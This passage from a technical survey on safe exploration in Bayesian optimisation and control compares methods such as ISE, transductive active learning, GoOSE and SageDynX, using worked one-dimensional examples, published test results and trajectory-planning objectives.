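Here ρₙ is the correlation between q(x) and q(z) under the current model, and τ(x) is the noise at x. The second factor is the share of the reading's variance that comes from q rather than noise. The reading provides −½ ln(1 − r²) of information about q(z). A state deep inside a large safe region can have high variance but an r² near zero for every z outside the region.

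### Asking only whether a state is safe

The controller may not need to know q(z) accurately. If the model gives z a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the value is quite uncertain, but there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that z is unsafe. Bottero and colleagues therefore base their 2022 algorithm, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), on a variable that is 1 if q(z) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that z is unsafe, the entropy of this variable is

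−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a state's safety label peaks at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats when p is one half. For the state with mean 3 it is about 0.01 nats, so no measurement anywhere could provide more information than that about whether the state is safe.

To find the information gain from a measurement at x, the controller needs the expected entropy at z after the reading. This average over all possible readings has no exact formula, so ISE approximates the entropy:

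1. The probability p depends only on m = μₙ(z)/σₙ(z), the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold.
2. Near m = 0 the entropy is approximately ln 2 − m²/π. ISE replaces it with the bell curve of the same height and curvature, ln 2 · exp(−cm²), where c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.
3. The controller can calculate in advance what the standard deviation at z will be after the measurement. Only the new mean is unpredictable, and it follows a normal distribution.
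4. The average of a bell curve over a normal distribution has an exact formula. With k = 1 − (1 − 2c)r², the information is approximately

 ln 2 · [ exp(−cm²) − √((1 − r²)/k) · exp(−cm²/k) ].

ISE then searches for the pair of states x and z with the largest value. The measured state x must lie in the pessimistic safe set, but z may be anywhere. Early on, the best z is usually just outside the safe set. Once measurements have shown which of those states are safe, the remaining uncertainty may be greater inside the set, and ISE returns to measuring there.

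For a fixed z, only r² depends on x, and the information increases with r². ISE therefore ranks measurements for that z in the same order as it would by their information about q(z). Using the yes-or-no question instead of q(z) affects the ranking only when ISE compares different values of z.

### The one-dimensional example again

After the first reading of 2 at x = 0, the safe set runs from −0.82 to 0.82. The point z = 1 has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe. The entropy of whether it is safe is 0.243 nats, and the approximation gives 0.245. The table compares two measurements, with a third column for a noisier sensor at 0.8.

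| | x = 0.5, noise 0.1 | x = 0.8, noise 0.1 | x = 0.8, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of q(x) beforehand | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share of the variance at z = 1 removed | 82% | 95% | 64% |
| Information about q(x) | 1.59 nats | 1.94 nats | 0.53 nats |
| Information about q(1) | 0.85 nats | 1.54 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Information about whether 1 is safe | 0.144 nats | 0.195 nats | 0.102 nats |

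With equal noise, every row favours measuring at 0.8. If the noise at 0.8 rises to 0.5, all three kinds of information favour measuring at 0.5 instead, but the standard deviation still favours 0.8. The noise alone causes this reversal, which appears even with information about q(x).

When ISE can choose any z, a measurement at 0.8 gives the most information about the safety of a state near 1.3, which has a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. The safety of states closer in is less uncertain, and a measurement at 0.8 reveals less about states further out. The largest information gains are 0.27 nats at 0.8, 0.18 at 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.8 with the noisier sensor, the same order as for z = 1.

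In the second round, uncertainty sampling and ISE choose different targets for reasons unrelated to noise. After the reading of 1.4 at x = 0.8, the safe set runs from −0.91 to 1.32. Uncertainty sampling sends the controller back to the left-hand edge, while ISE selects the right-hand edge.

| | Left edge, −0.91 | Right edge, 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation beforehand | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| State z that the reading tells most about | −1.4 | 1.7 |
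| Chance that this state is unsafe | 20% | 27% |
| Information about whether it is safe | 0.30 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Width added to the safe set if the reading matches the prediction | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Either reading would remove about 85 per cent of the variance at its z, but the safety of the state on the right is less certain, so there is more to learn about it. However, uncertainty sampling does better in the last row. ISE measures information about a single state, and finding out that the state is unsafe counts as much as finding out that it is safe, so maximizing ISE is not the same as enlarging the safe set. Bottero and colleagues considered averaging the information over all z instead, but the average has no exact formula. They expect the best x for one z to do well on average too, because the functions are smooth.

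### How ISE performs in tests

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, which measures the most uncertain expander. They gave both methods the same GP-based safe set and a confidence multiplier of 2, so the methods differed only in how they chose targets.

The first test used 100 random functions on a square 5 units wide, with 100 measurements per function. ISE certified at least as much of the square as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants tried. It did about as well as the rule from the quadrotor experiment, which finds expanders with an imaginary measurement and needs no Lipschitz constant. The gain over StageOpt may therefore come largely from dropping the Lipschitz constant. For every method, between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of measurements were unsafe.

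The length scale in this test was 0.1, so the square was 50 length scales wide and 100 measurements could not cover it. With a length scale of 1.6, ISE eventually found the same safe set as StageOpt-style exploration. This suggests that selecting doubtful states first does not make ISE leave parts of the reachable set uncertified.

Two control tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated test problems. In one, ISE explored two gains of a pendulum controller that had to keep the angular velocity below 0.5 radians per second, and it certified the full safe set. In the other, it explored three gains of a controller that had to balance a pole on a cart without letting it tilt more than 0.28 radians (16°). ISE and StageOpt needed similar numbers of measurements. On average, 5.5 per cent of ISE's measurements and 5.0 per cent of StageOpt's were unsafe.

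These rates are more worrying than the small difference between them. With a multiplier of 2, a state at the edge of the safe set should have only about a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe. An average above 5 per cent means that the GP modelled the cart-pole constraint poorly, and choosing a different target cannot correct that.

StageOpt is difficult to use in higher dimensions because it works on a grid. The grid in the first test had 700 points per dimension, and the same spacing in five dimensions would need about 170 trillion points. ISE needs no grid, and its safe set kept growing in a five-dimensional test. However, it has to search over x and z together, so a ten-dimensional problem becomes a search over 20 variables with many local optima. In nine and ten dimensions, Bottero and colleagues confined each search to a randomly chosen line.

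The nine- and ten-dimensional tests also had unequal noise. The function had two equally high peaks, one in each half of the domain, and the noise variance was 0.05 in one half and 0.5 in the other. Reaching a given precision by averaging takes ten times as many readings in the noisy half. StageOpt and the imaginary-measurement rule did not account for this difference and stayed close to the starting point for longer. Over 70 runs, ISE certified states with higher values in the same number of measurements. The function was positive everywhere, so the tests show how fast each method expands its safe set but cannot reveal a safety failure.

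ISE has this advantage only if the controller has the correct noise level for each state. If an engineer underestimates the noise in one region, ISE will overestimate how informative measurements there are.

### What a wrong Lipschitz constant does

The clearest test of the Lipschitz constant used the function q(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05, with the seed at 0. The function rises steeply to the left of the seed, where every state is clearly safe, and levels off just above the threshold to the right. With a multiplier of 2, certifying a state far to the right requires a standard deviation of at most 0.025. Since the noise had a standard deviation of 0.22, that precision is equivalent to averaging about 80 measurements at one state. Good exploration should certify the left quickly and spend most of its measurements at the right-hand edge.

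StageOpt moved towards the edge of the safe set only with a suitable Lipschitz constant L. It wasted measurements on the left when L was too small, and when L was too large it ran out of expanders as soon as the predicted values approached the threshold. ISE always tends towards the edge and doesn't require L.

Hübotter and colleagues add two objections to using L. L describes the steepest slope anywhere, so a constraint that is steep in one direction slows expansion in a direction where it is flat. L also stays fixed while the model learns. An L derived from the norm bound B is safe to assume, but they point out that it is typically so large that the safe set hardly grows.

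*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* identifies expanders directly from the norm bound. It multiplies the norm by the kernel distance between two states, so the engineer still has to know the norm. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which Fiedler and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies instead on a known upper bound on L. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Menn and colleagues have applied a Lipschitz-based safe algorithm to a car's steering controller. ISE chooses targets without L, but its safety guarantee still depends on B through the confidence multiplier.

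### A weaker guarantee, and a later one

The 2022 theorem for ISE shows that if the safe set stops growing at some point and the predicted values in it remain bounded, the variance at every safe state eventually falls below any chosen level. Under these conditions, ISE cannot forever neglect an uncertain part of the safe set that could have led to expansion. The theorem does not show that ISE finds every state it could safely certify, a guarantee that SafeOpt has under its Lipschitz assumption.

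The number of measurements given by the theorem is too large to be of practical use. With the noise of 0.1 from the one-dimensional example and predicted values of up to 2, the theorem guarantees a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout the safe set only after more than 10²¹ measurements. ISE gains almost no information about safety from measuring a state already classified as safe. This makes ISE efficient in practice, but it also makes the theorem's number very large, because the proof relies on reaching the point where this tiny gain is the largest one left.

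In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for a finite set of states. They define the largest reachable safe set by starting from the seed and repeatedly adding the states that every GP with correct intervals would certify once its interval half-width is at most ε throughout the current set. With probability at least 1 − δ, ISE certifies this whole set after finitely many measurements. The bound on the number of measurements contains the same tiny gain as before and is also multiplied by the number of safe states, so it is even further from a useful estimate.

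### Searching for the best safe state as well

The 2024 paper also extends ISE to optimisation with ISE-BO, which combines ISE with max-value entropy search, an earlier method that chooses the measurement that would give the most information about the objective's highest value. For each safe state, ISE-BO calculates how much information a measurement there would give about some state's safety, and how much it would give about the best value within the safe set. It then measures the state where the larger of these two quantities is greatest.

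Both quantities are in nats, which avoids SafeOpt's problem of comparing interval widths in different physical units. Bottero and colleagues still say the comparison works best when the objective and the constraint have the same scale.

ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt on 50 pairs of random two-dimensional functions and in tuning two gains of a simulated Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm. It did better than SafeOpt in two other tests. In one, it had to pass through a region where the constraint was barely satisfied, and SafeOpt was slow if L was too high or too low. The other used four and six dimensions with unequal noise. These results suggest that an engineer has little to gain by switching from SafeOpt to ISE-BO when the noise is equal and L is well chosen.

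Max-value entropy search confined to the safe set matched the other two methods when the objective was also the constraint, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place to look for the optimum. It did very badly when the objective and constraint were unrelated, because seeking information about the optimum within the current safe set does not favor measurements that could expand the set.

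### Reducing uncertainty about a chosen region

ISE focuses on one doubtful state at a time, whereas transductive active learning, which Hübotter and colleagues developed independently of the 2024 extension, considers a whole region of interest. The engineer specifies a target set A, which the controller should learn about, and a sample set S, where it may measure. The sets may overlap or be disjoint. For safe exploration, S is the pessimistic safe set, and A could be the undecided states outside it.

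Hübotter and colleagues study two rules. ITL selects the measurement in S that gives the most information about the values of q on A jointly. VTL selects the measurement that leaves the smallest total variance over A. If A contains only the state 1 in the one-dimensional example, both rules select 0.8 when the noise is equal. Measuring there reduces the standard deviation at 1 from 0.80 to 0.17. Measuring at 0.5 reduces it to 0.34, and measuring at 0.8 with the noisier sensor reduces it to 0.48.

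The two rules differ when A contains several related states. VTL adds up their variances separately. ITL accounts for their correlations, so it doesn't count the same information twice when two target states are almost certain to have similar values.

The best place to measure can be outside the target region. In simulations with the smooth squared-exponential kernel, ITL sometimes measured there even when it could measure inside, because readings further away helped determine the function's shape. Uncertainty sampling did worse than both ITL and VTL, whether it covered the whole sample set or only the part inside the target. The rules also work outside control. When selecting training images for a classifier, ITL picked relevant ones at more than twice the rate of a standard similarity search.

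Some uncertainty about A, which Hübotter and colleagues call the irreducible uncertainty, may remain however long the controller measures in S. Suppose S contains only x = 0 in the one-dimensional example. The first noisy reading lowers the standard deviation at x = 1 to 0.797, and even perfect knowledge of q(0) would lower it only to 0.795. Further readings at 0 therefore barely reduce the uncertainty at x = 1, but this can't be seen from the interval at 0 alone.

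Hübotter and colleagues prove that, under both rules, the variance at each target state approaches this limit. After n measurements, the variance exceeds the limit by an amount at most proportional to γ(A, S)/√n, where γ(A, S) is the most information about the target region A that n measurements in S can provide. The bound is tighter for a smaller target region because γ(A, S) is smaller.

The proof assumes diminishing returns: a measurement is worth less the more data the controller already has. This holds exactly for ITL with a GP when every state in S also belongs to A, but ITL is then identical to uncertainty sampling if all measurements are equally noisy. When ITL differs from uncertainty sampling, the assumption may hold only approximately, and Hübotter and colleagues extend their analysis to cover this.

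### Transductive learning for safe optimisation

To find the best safe state, Hübotter and colleagues let A contain every state in the optimistic safe set that could still be the optimum. These states may lie inside or outside the pessimistic safe set, so one rule covers both expansion and optimisation. The controller expands the safe set only towards places where the optimum might be, whereas SafeOpt expands it in every direction. Hübotter and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every measurement is safe and the result eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of the best state in the largest reachable safe set.

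SafeOpt also looks only one step ahead, because an expander must be able to certify a new state directly. ITL can select a measurement because it helps certify a state several steps away. In one experiment, ITL got past a local barrier that stopped SafeOpt. This is an advantage when tuning controller gains, but for a vehicle, certifying a safe area beyond an obstacle is useful only if the vehicle can also get there.

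Hübotter and colleagues tested ITL and VTL on a one-dimensional problem, a two-dimensional problem and the tuning of a simulated quadcopter with unknown dynamics. They used 10 random seeds for each synthetic problem and 25 for the quadcopter. Both rules matched or outperformed SafeOpt and ISE in all three, without violating a constraint. SafeOpt was much slower on the one-dimensional and quadcopter problems, even when it had the true Lipschitz constants. VTL did slightly better than ITL, probably because the variance at each individual state determines whether the controller may enter it.

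ISE did badly on the two-dimensional problem, but the score was the distance from the best safe value, which ISE does not search for. The test therefore shows that expansion alone is a poor way to optimise, but it gives little evidence about how well ISE expands the safe set.

### Why many newer methods still use variance

Some methods still use uncertainty sampling. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* states its goal as maximising an information measure, but in practice it looks for inputs with high variance and filters out unsafe ones. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) keeps SafeOpt's sets of expanders and possible maximisers and picks the action that most reduces uncertainty about the objective or the constraint, whichever is more uncertain.

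Convenience may explain part of this, since computing a variance takes one formula and ISE needs a search over pairs of states. The benefit is also uncertain. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) trains a neural network in simulation to choose safe measurements quickly. Its training objective rewards entropy and safety but omits mutual information, which is awkward to compute under a safety constraint and showed no benefit in preliminary experiments. Those experiments are unpublished, and they aren't direct evidence against ISE because they concerned information about values on a grid of states.

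*Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) deals with yes-or-no measurements, in which a verifier accepts or rejects each design. A design counts as safe if the verifier would accept it with at least a required probability. The paper analyses a learner that always queries the most uncertain design in its certified set. Unlike a reading of q, a "yes" from the verifier doesn't show how far above the threshold a design is. If the required probability is 95 per cent, the answer for a certified design is at least 95 per cent likely to be "yes", so it carries at most 0.20 nats of information. The first reading in the one-dimensional example gave 2.31 nats, so a learner with a verifier would need at least 12 answers to gain as much.

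## Choosing targets that serve a task

A rover driving to a rock 200 metres to the north doesn't need to map how far the safe ground extends to the south. Most of the rules described so far would make it do so anyway, because they stop only when no uncertain targets remain in any direction. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, show how this wastes measurements in a search for a function's maximum. The maximum was already in the safe set, but StageOpt took many of its measurements near the edge, where the values were barely above the threshold.

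Prajapat and colleagues warn that an alternative strategy, repeatedly driving to the permitted state closest to the goal and measuring there, can get stuck. Suppose the goal is 10 metres north of a car, and an unmapped wall 8 metres wide is centred across the direct path, 5 metres from the car. The car drives up to the middle of the wall, 5 metres from the goal. To get around the wall, it would have to pass one of the ends, which are 6.4 metres from the goal. Every move towards an end takes the car further from the goal, so it stays where it is.

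The solution is to choose the goal from the optimistic set and the measurements from the pessimistic set. The optimistic set still includes the unexplored ground around and behind the wall, so the controller keeps looking for a route past it until the data rule out every one.

### GoOSE

Goal Oriented Safe Exploration (GoOSE), a 2019 method by Turchetta and colleagues, adds safety to an existing algorithm that lacks it. That algorithm, called the oracle, could be an ordinary Bayesian optimiser that suggests controller gains. For a rover with a fixed destination, the destination replaces the oracle's suggestions.

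GoOSE works on a finite set of states and keeps two sets, one of them pessimistic. To build the pessimistic set, it repeats SafeMDP's safe, reach and return tests until they add no more states, whereas SafeMDP applies them only once per measurement. If each state in a chain of 50 is known with enough certainty to certify the next, SafeMDP needs 49 rounds to add them all, while GoOSE needs one.

The optimistic set uses the same tests with favourable values. A state x passes the safety test if some state z already in the set satisfies

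uₙ(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0.

The optimistic set therefore contains the states that the controller might still be able to certify, reach and leave. This condition is stricter than requiring only that a state's own upper bound be positive.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The oracle suggests a state x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic set, the system tries it and gives the result to the oracle, which makes its next suggestion.
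3. If not, GoOSE lists the permitted states whose intervals are wider than ε. Only these are worth measuring.
4. It ranks the undecided states outside the pessimistic set by their usefulness for reaching x*.
5. It goes down this ranking until it finds an undecided state that a favourable reading at some listed state could certify directly.
6. Among the listed states that could do this, it measures the one with the widest interval and updates both sets.
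7. If x* has entered the pessimistic set, the system tries it. If x* has dropped out of the optimistic set, the oracle must suggest another state. Otherwise, GoOSE returns to step 3.

The ranking in step 4 determines how directly GoOSE works towards x*. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking each undecided state by the total weight of the minimum-weight path from it to x* within the optimistic set. The engineer chooses the weight of each step. Steps between states with similar safety values could have low weights, for example, because one such state helps certify the next. If every undecided state has the same rank, the target rule is the same as SafeMDP's.

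The map of five places shows how GoOSE handles a bad suggestion. The robot can move safely between A and B, and the oracle suggests E, which is safe but lies beyond the unsafe place D. Until the robot has measured B accurately, q(B) might be high enough to certify D, which is more than 2 kilometres away. GoOSE therefore measures at B. The value there is 1.5, which can't certify anything more than 1.5 kilometres away, so GoOSE removes D from the optimistic set. It also removes E, because the only road to E runs through D.

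### What GoOSE guarantees and how it performed

With high probability, GoOSE never visits an unsafe state, whatever ranking it uses. Its bound on the number of safety measurements, like SafeOpt's, includes the number of safely reachable states as a factor. In the worst case, GoOSE may need as many measurements as full exploration, but only if the oracle's suggestions require them.

Turchetta and colleagues also prove that, if the oracle always makes the same suggestion when given the same data, the system tries the same states under GoOSE as it would if the oracle had a fixed safe set from the start. This set contains every state that the controller could certify by learning q to within ε. If an optimiser is guaranteed to approach the best value, that guarantee therefore still holds within this set, apart from the extra safety measurements.

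GoOSE was tested on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two, with GP-UCB, the optimisation algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, as the oracle. On average, its measurements came closer to the best safely reachable value than those of SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially in two dimensions, where the safe set has a longer boundary. However, the objective was also the constraint, so values near the boundary were always low and measuring there worsened a method's average. GoOSE's advantage could be smaller when safety and performance are separate quantities.

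Other tests measured how soon a robot could find a safe path to a fixed destination. In 800 random grid worlds with sides of 20 to 90 squares, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. The Mars tests used maps of 16 sites, with four pairs of start and destination per map. The maps had sides of 100 to 150 squares, and each square was 10 metres wide. The table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's. SEO is a method that Wachi and colleagues published in 2018.

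| Method | Measurements before the first path | Travel cost | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

SEO took more measurements than GoOSE but drove the rover about one-eighteenth as far, because it tries to minimise travel. Unlike GoOSE, it isn't guaranteed to find a path if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could reduce its travel by ranking states far from the rover lower.

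These experiments provide little evidence about safe return. The limit applied equally to slopes up and down, so the rover could retrace any safe path, and no crater could trap it. As in SafeMDP's rover experiment, the controller also used a smaller multiplier than the theorem requires. The multiplier was 3 standard deviations by the paper's interval formula, or 1.73 by its theorem. GoOSE assumes that moves have deterministic outcomes, and a modified version often violated the constraint in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, where outcomes were random.

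### An optimistic goal and a pessimistic goal

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so it can't use GoOSE directly. Prajapat and colleagues describe the task with a loss function ρ(x), such as the squared distance from a requested position. The aim is to bring the car to rest where ρ is as low as possible. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the optimistic goal, the resting state with the lowest loss that the car could reach and return from if every state with uₙ(x) ≥ ε were safe.
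2. Find the pessimistic goal, the resting state with the lowest loss that the car can reach and return from within the pessimistic set.
3. If the pessimistic goal has a loss no higher than the optimistic one, drive there and stop exploring.
4. Otherwise, consider the reachable and returnable states in the pessimistic set whose intervals are at least ε wide. Measure at the one nearest to the optimistic goal, return to the home set, and start again.

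"Nearest" can mean straight-line distance, travel time, or a combination of distance and loss. Step 4 applies the ε-threshold rule, which can leave several states to choose from, and picks the nearest. The threshold also keeps the car from getting stuck in front of the wall. Once measurements there have narrowed the intervals to less than ε, those states no longer qualify, and the nearest remaining target is further along the wall.

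To apply the rule to the one-dimensional example, suppose a slow vehicle that can stop anywhere starts at x = 0, with a requested goal of 1.5 and ε = 0.5. After the first reading, which is 2, the safe set ends at 0.82, but the upper bound at 1.5 is about 2.5. The optimistic goal is therefore 1.5 and the pessimistic goal is 0.82. As before, the vehicle reads 1.4 at 0.8, which moves the edge of the safe set to 1.32.

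It measures next at 1.32. If the reading matches the model's prediction of 0.78, the edge moves to about 1.66, and the vehicle can drive to its goal after three measurements. Uncertainty sampling would have sent the vehicle back to −0.91 for the third measurement. A reading there would have removed only 11 per cent of the variance at 1.5, compared with 92 per cent for the reading at 1.32.

### When the requested goal is unsafe or unreachable

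Exploration can begin before the requested goal is known to be safe. If the goal is unsafe, measurements near it should eventually bring its upper bound below ε, and the optimistic goal then moves to the next best state. The same happens if every route to the goal is blocked.

Suppose the vehicle in the example measures 1.0 instead of 1.4 at x = 0.8. The safe set then ends at 1.14. The vehicle next measures 0.1 at x = 1.13, just inside the edge. The upper bound at the requested goal of 1.5 is now −0.08, so the goal is unsafe with high probability. The optimistic goal moves back to about 1.05, the last state the vehicle could reach without the upper bound falling below 0.5. The pessimistic set still extends to 1.14, which is closer to 1.5 than the optimistic goal is, so the vehicle stops there.

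A requested goal of 3 would have had the same result. The upper bound at 3 is still about 1.4, so that state may well be safe, but the vehicle would have to pass through the states around 1.5 to reach it. The controller can therefore reject the goal without learning whether it is safe.

Prajapat and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car whose requested position was unsafe. The car settled at the best position it could safely reach and return from, and it didn't explore the whole area. In another simulation, a large obstacle stood in front of a reachable goal, and the car had to explore almost everything to find the way around. How much exploration is avoided therefore depends on the obstacles' locations as well as the goal.

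When the optimistic goal changes, the data can rule out only those routes to the old goal and back that keep q at or above ε throughout and fit within the time horizon, so their statement that there can't be a safe route is slightly too strong. The optimistic goal may also change because the home set has grown and a better state has come within range.

### The regret guarantee

Regret is the extra loss from not having been in the best state from the beginning. Prajapat and colleagues compare the car's loss at each moment with the lowest loss ρ* among states that it could reach and return from while keeping the true q at or above ε. The average regret over a time τ is

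(1/τ) ∫₀^τ [ρ(x(t)) − ρ*] dt.

With high probability, the average regret is provably at most a constant divided by τ. Exploration ends within n* rounds, the limit derived earlier, and each round takes at most T + T_c. Afterwards, the car stays in a state whose loss is no higher than ρ*. If the extra loss never exceeds M, the total regret is therefore at most M·n*·(T + T_c). For example, if exploration takes 10 minutes and M is 100, the average regret is at most 10 after 100 minutes and at most 1 after 1,000.

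The guarantee requires a bounded norm for q, an information capacity that grows slowly enough, and a suitable home set. The reachable returnable sets must have a regular shape, and the system must satisfy the controllability assumption that excludes the one-way pendulum. The loss must be continuous and bounded. The proof also assumes that some resting state attains ρ*, which holds if the loss depends only on position and the car can stop wherever it can go.

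The constant doesn't show the benefit of exploring towards a goal, because n* is also the limit for exploring everything. As in GoOSE's theorem, the worst case is a task that requires exploring the whole region.

### Pursuing a task while learning the dynamics

The two methods above assume that the system can reach a chosen state exactly. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, drop this assumption. In their setting, the constraints are known, the dynamics f are unknown, and the system has to learn during a single run without resets. The controller chooses a policy for the next few steps instead of a target state.

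A policy is pessimistically safe if it satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every dynamics model that fits the GP's confidence intervals for the next state, as SafeMPC plans do. It is optimistically safe if it does so with a margin of ε under at least one of these models.

The sampling rule asks for a pessimistically safe policy that, under at least one plausible model, passes through a state and input where the interval is at least ε_d wide. The real system may never get there. But if it stays close to the predicted path, it ends up near the uncertain pair and learns from measuring there. If it strays far from the path, the prediction must have been poor somewhere along the way, so the measurements taken there are informative too. Prajapat and colleagues prove that every such run passes through at least one pair whose interval is at least ε_c wide, provided that

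ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + η)·Σ (L + L_w)ʲ,

where j runs from 0 to one less than the number of steps in the plan. L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy, L_w is the corresponding constant for the interval width, and η is the largest possible noise.

The sum can be large. For a ten-step plan with L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and no noise, ε_d is 2.6 times ε_c. The margin ε in the paper's exploration theorem must then be more than 165 times ε_c, assuming the policies have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With noise, the theorem does not cover any ε below about 125 times η, however long the system explores. If L is 1.5, ε_d alone rises to 19 times ε_c.

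### SageDynX

The full algorithm, SageDynX, uses the same comparison as the goal-directed rule, but with total reward over a fixed number of steps H instead of the loss at a final position. In each round, it does the following:

1. Calculate the highest reward that any optimistically safe policy could earn under any plausible model.
2. Calculate the highest reward that the controller can guarantee with a pessimistically safe policy.
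3. If the second is within Kε of the first, where K is a constant, return to the safe set and use the policy from step 2.
4. Otherwise, choose a pessimistically safe policy that satisfies the sampling rule and also serves the task, for example by staying close to the best optimistic path.
5. Follow it until the system has taken an informative measurement, update the model, and plan again from the current state.

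If step 4 finds no such policy from the current state, the system follows its previous plan back to the safe set and tries again from there. Otherwise, it must keep a way back available but doesn't have to return after each measurement.

By the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at all times and the algorithm ends after finitely many rounds. The final policy earns within Kε of the best reward from any starting state in the safe set. This comparison covers only policies that keep a margin of ε and that the controller can reach from its known safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones.

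The theorem requires the dynamics to have a bounded norm and known Lipschitz constants. It also requires a safe set in which the system can stay and move around under every plausible model. Within that set, the dynamics must already be known to within ε_c, which is demanding when ε_c has to be a hundredth of ε or less.

Prajapat and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs in the worst case. With n state variables and the squared-exponential kernel, this bound grows like (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(n/2), while the upper bound for their own algorithm grows like (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2n). They describe the two as matching up to logarithmic factors, but for six state variables and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor in the upper bound is about 900,000 times the one in the lower bound, so an algorithm that needs far fewer measurements may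 be possible.

Two simulations tested SageDynX with ten random seeds each. A drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and a car with four state variables had to follow a race track. The baselines included a controller that never updated its model and a two-stage controller that explored first and then pursued the task. Regret was the vehicle's distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge of the dynamics would have taken it.

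SageDynX took 32 milliseconds on average to compute a control sequence for the car, fast enough for real-time use. Its cumulative regret was about a tenth that of the other two controllers. However, the two-stage controller had to explore for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, accumulating regret throughout, and a shorter first stage might have narrowed the gap. The experiments left out the safety margin that the theory requires when the controller checks only a sample of the plausible models, so they test performance but not the safety guarantee.

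Prajapat and colleagues name two limitations: planning for the largest possible noise at every step may be too conservative, and the reward guarantee covers only H steps. A policy can therefore score well over those steps but leave the system in a poor state for later ones.

### What a single task leaves unexplored

Exploring for a task leaves much of the safe region uncertified. In the one-dimensional example, the vehicle reached x = 1.5 after three measurements, but the left edge of the safe set had moved only from −0.82 to −0.94. If the vehicle's next goal is −1.5, it has to drive back 2.44 units before it can make a useful measurement. Uncertainty sampling would already have measured on the left side.

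The measurements from the first task are still valid for the second, and they help more when the tasks overlap more. A delivery robot that uses the same corridors every day may never need to explore the rest of the building, but a rescue robot may have to go anywhere at short notice, with little time for careful measurement.

The Mars results give a rough estimate of how many destinations a rover must have before exploring the whole region first takes fewer measurements. GoOSE found its first path with 30 per cent of SafeMDP's measurements. If each new destination needed as many measurements as the first, GoOSE would need more for four destinations than SafeMDP needed for one. In practice, GoOSE could reuse some of the ground it had already certified, and SafeMDP might not yet have found paths to the other three destinations. The true number is therefore probably higher than four, but for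 a rover with dozens of scattered destinations, exploring the whole region first could well take fewer measurements.

The same applies to learned dynamics. SageDynX stops exploring when its model is good enough for one reward function, and the model may be poor at speeds or angles that the task never required. The two-stage controller's early exploration counted purely as a loss in the experiments, although some of the data it produced could have been useful for a second task.

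An engineer can switch between approaches. Prajapat and colleagues show that their planner explores the whole region if its optimistic goal is the most uncertain state in the optimistic set and it stops only when every permitted target's uncertainty is below ε. A rover could therefore explore towards its destinations while it has work to do and explore the whole region when it is idle.

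## Planning informative trajectories instead of single targets

The methods above choose a state to measure and then plan a route to it, which can mean a long trip for one reading. In the one-dimensional example, after the readings at 0 and 0.8, uncertainty sampling sends the vehicle 1.71 units back to the left-hand edge of the safe set. One reading there provides 1.9 nats of information about q. Taking another reading on the way, at −0.5, would raise the total to 2.4 nats without adding distance, but a rule that scores only the destination ignores this gain.

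The loss is greater when the dynamics are unknown, because every step then provides data on how the system responds to an input. A planner that scores the whole trajectory can account for this data.

### Scoring every step of a plan

Model predictive control, which SafeMPC used to guarantee a return, is a natural way to do this. Such a controller normally picks the inputs that minimise some cost. To make it explore, an engineer can replace the cost with the uncertainty along the plan and maximise

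Σₜ Σⱼ σₙ,ⱼ(xₜ, aₜ),

where t runs over the steps of the plan and σₙ,ⱼ is the GP's standard deviation for the j-th component of the next state. The constraints remain those of SafeMPC, so the objective affects only which safe plan the controller picks.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective. It takes little compute because the GP stays fixed while the controller plans. But if the components have different units, such as an angle and an angular velocity, the engineer has to scale them, or the component with the larger numbers will dominate the sum.

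### Counting the same information twice

Because the GP is fixed, the sum also leaves out what the first reading on a trip would reveal about the second. If the two states are close together, the readings provide overlapping information, which the sum counts twice.

Suppose the vehicle in the one-dimensional example has measured only at 0 and can take two readings on its next trip. The table compares three plans.

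| Planned readings | Sum of standard deviations | Information if counted separately | Joint information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 twice | 1.38 | 3.89 nats | 2.29 nats |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 1.32 | 3.79 nats | 2.30 nats |
| −0.5 and 0.8 | 1.17 | 3.53 nats | 3.31 nats |

Ranking the plans by the sum leads to choosing the least informative of the three, which is staying at 0.8 and measuring twice. Adding up the information from each reading separately leads to the same mistake.

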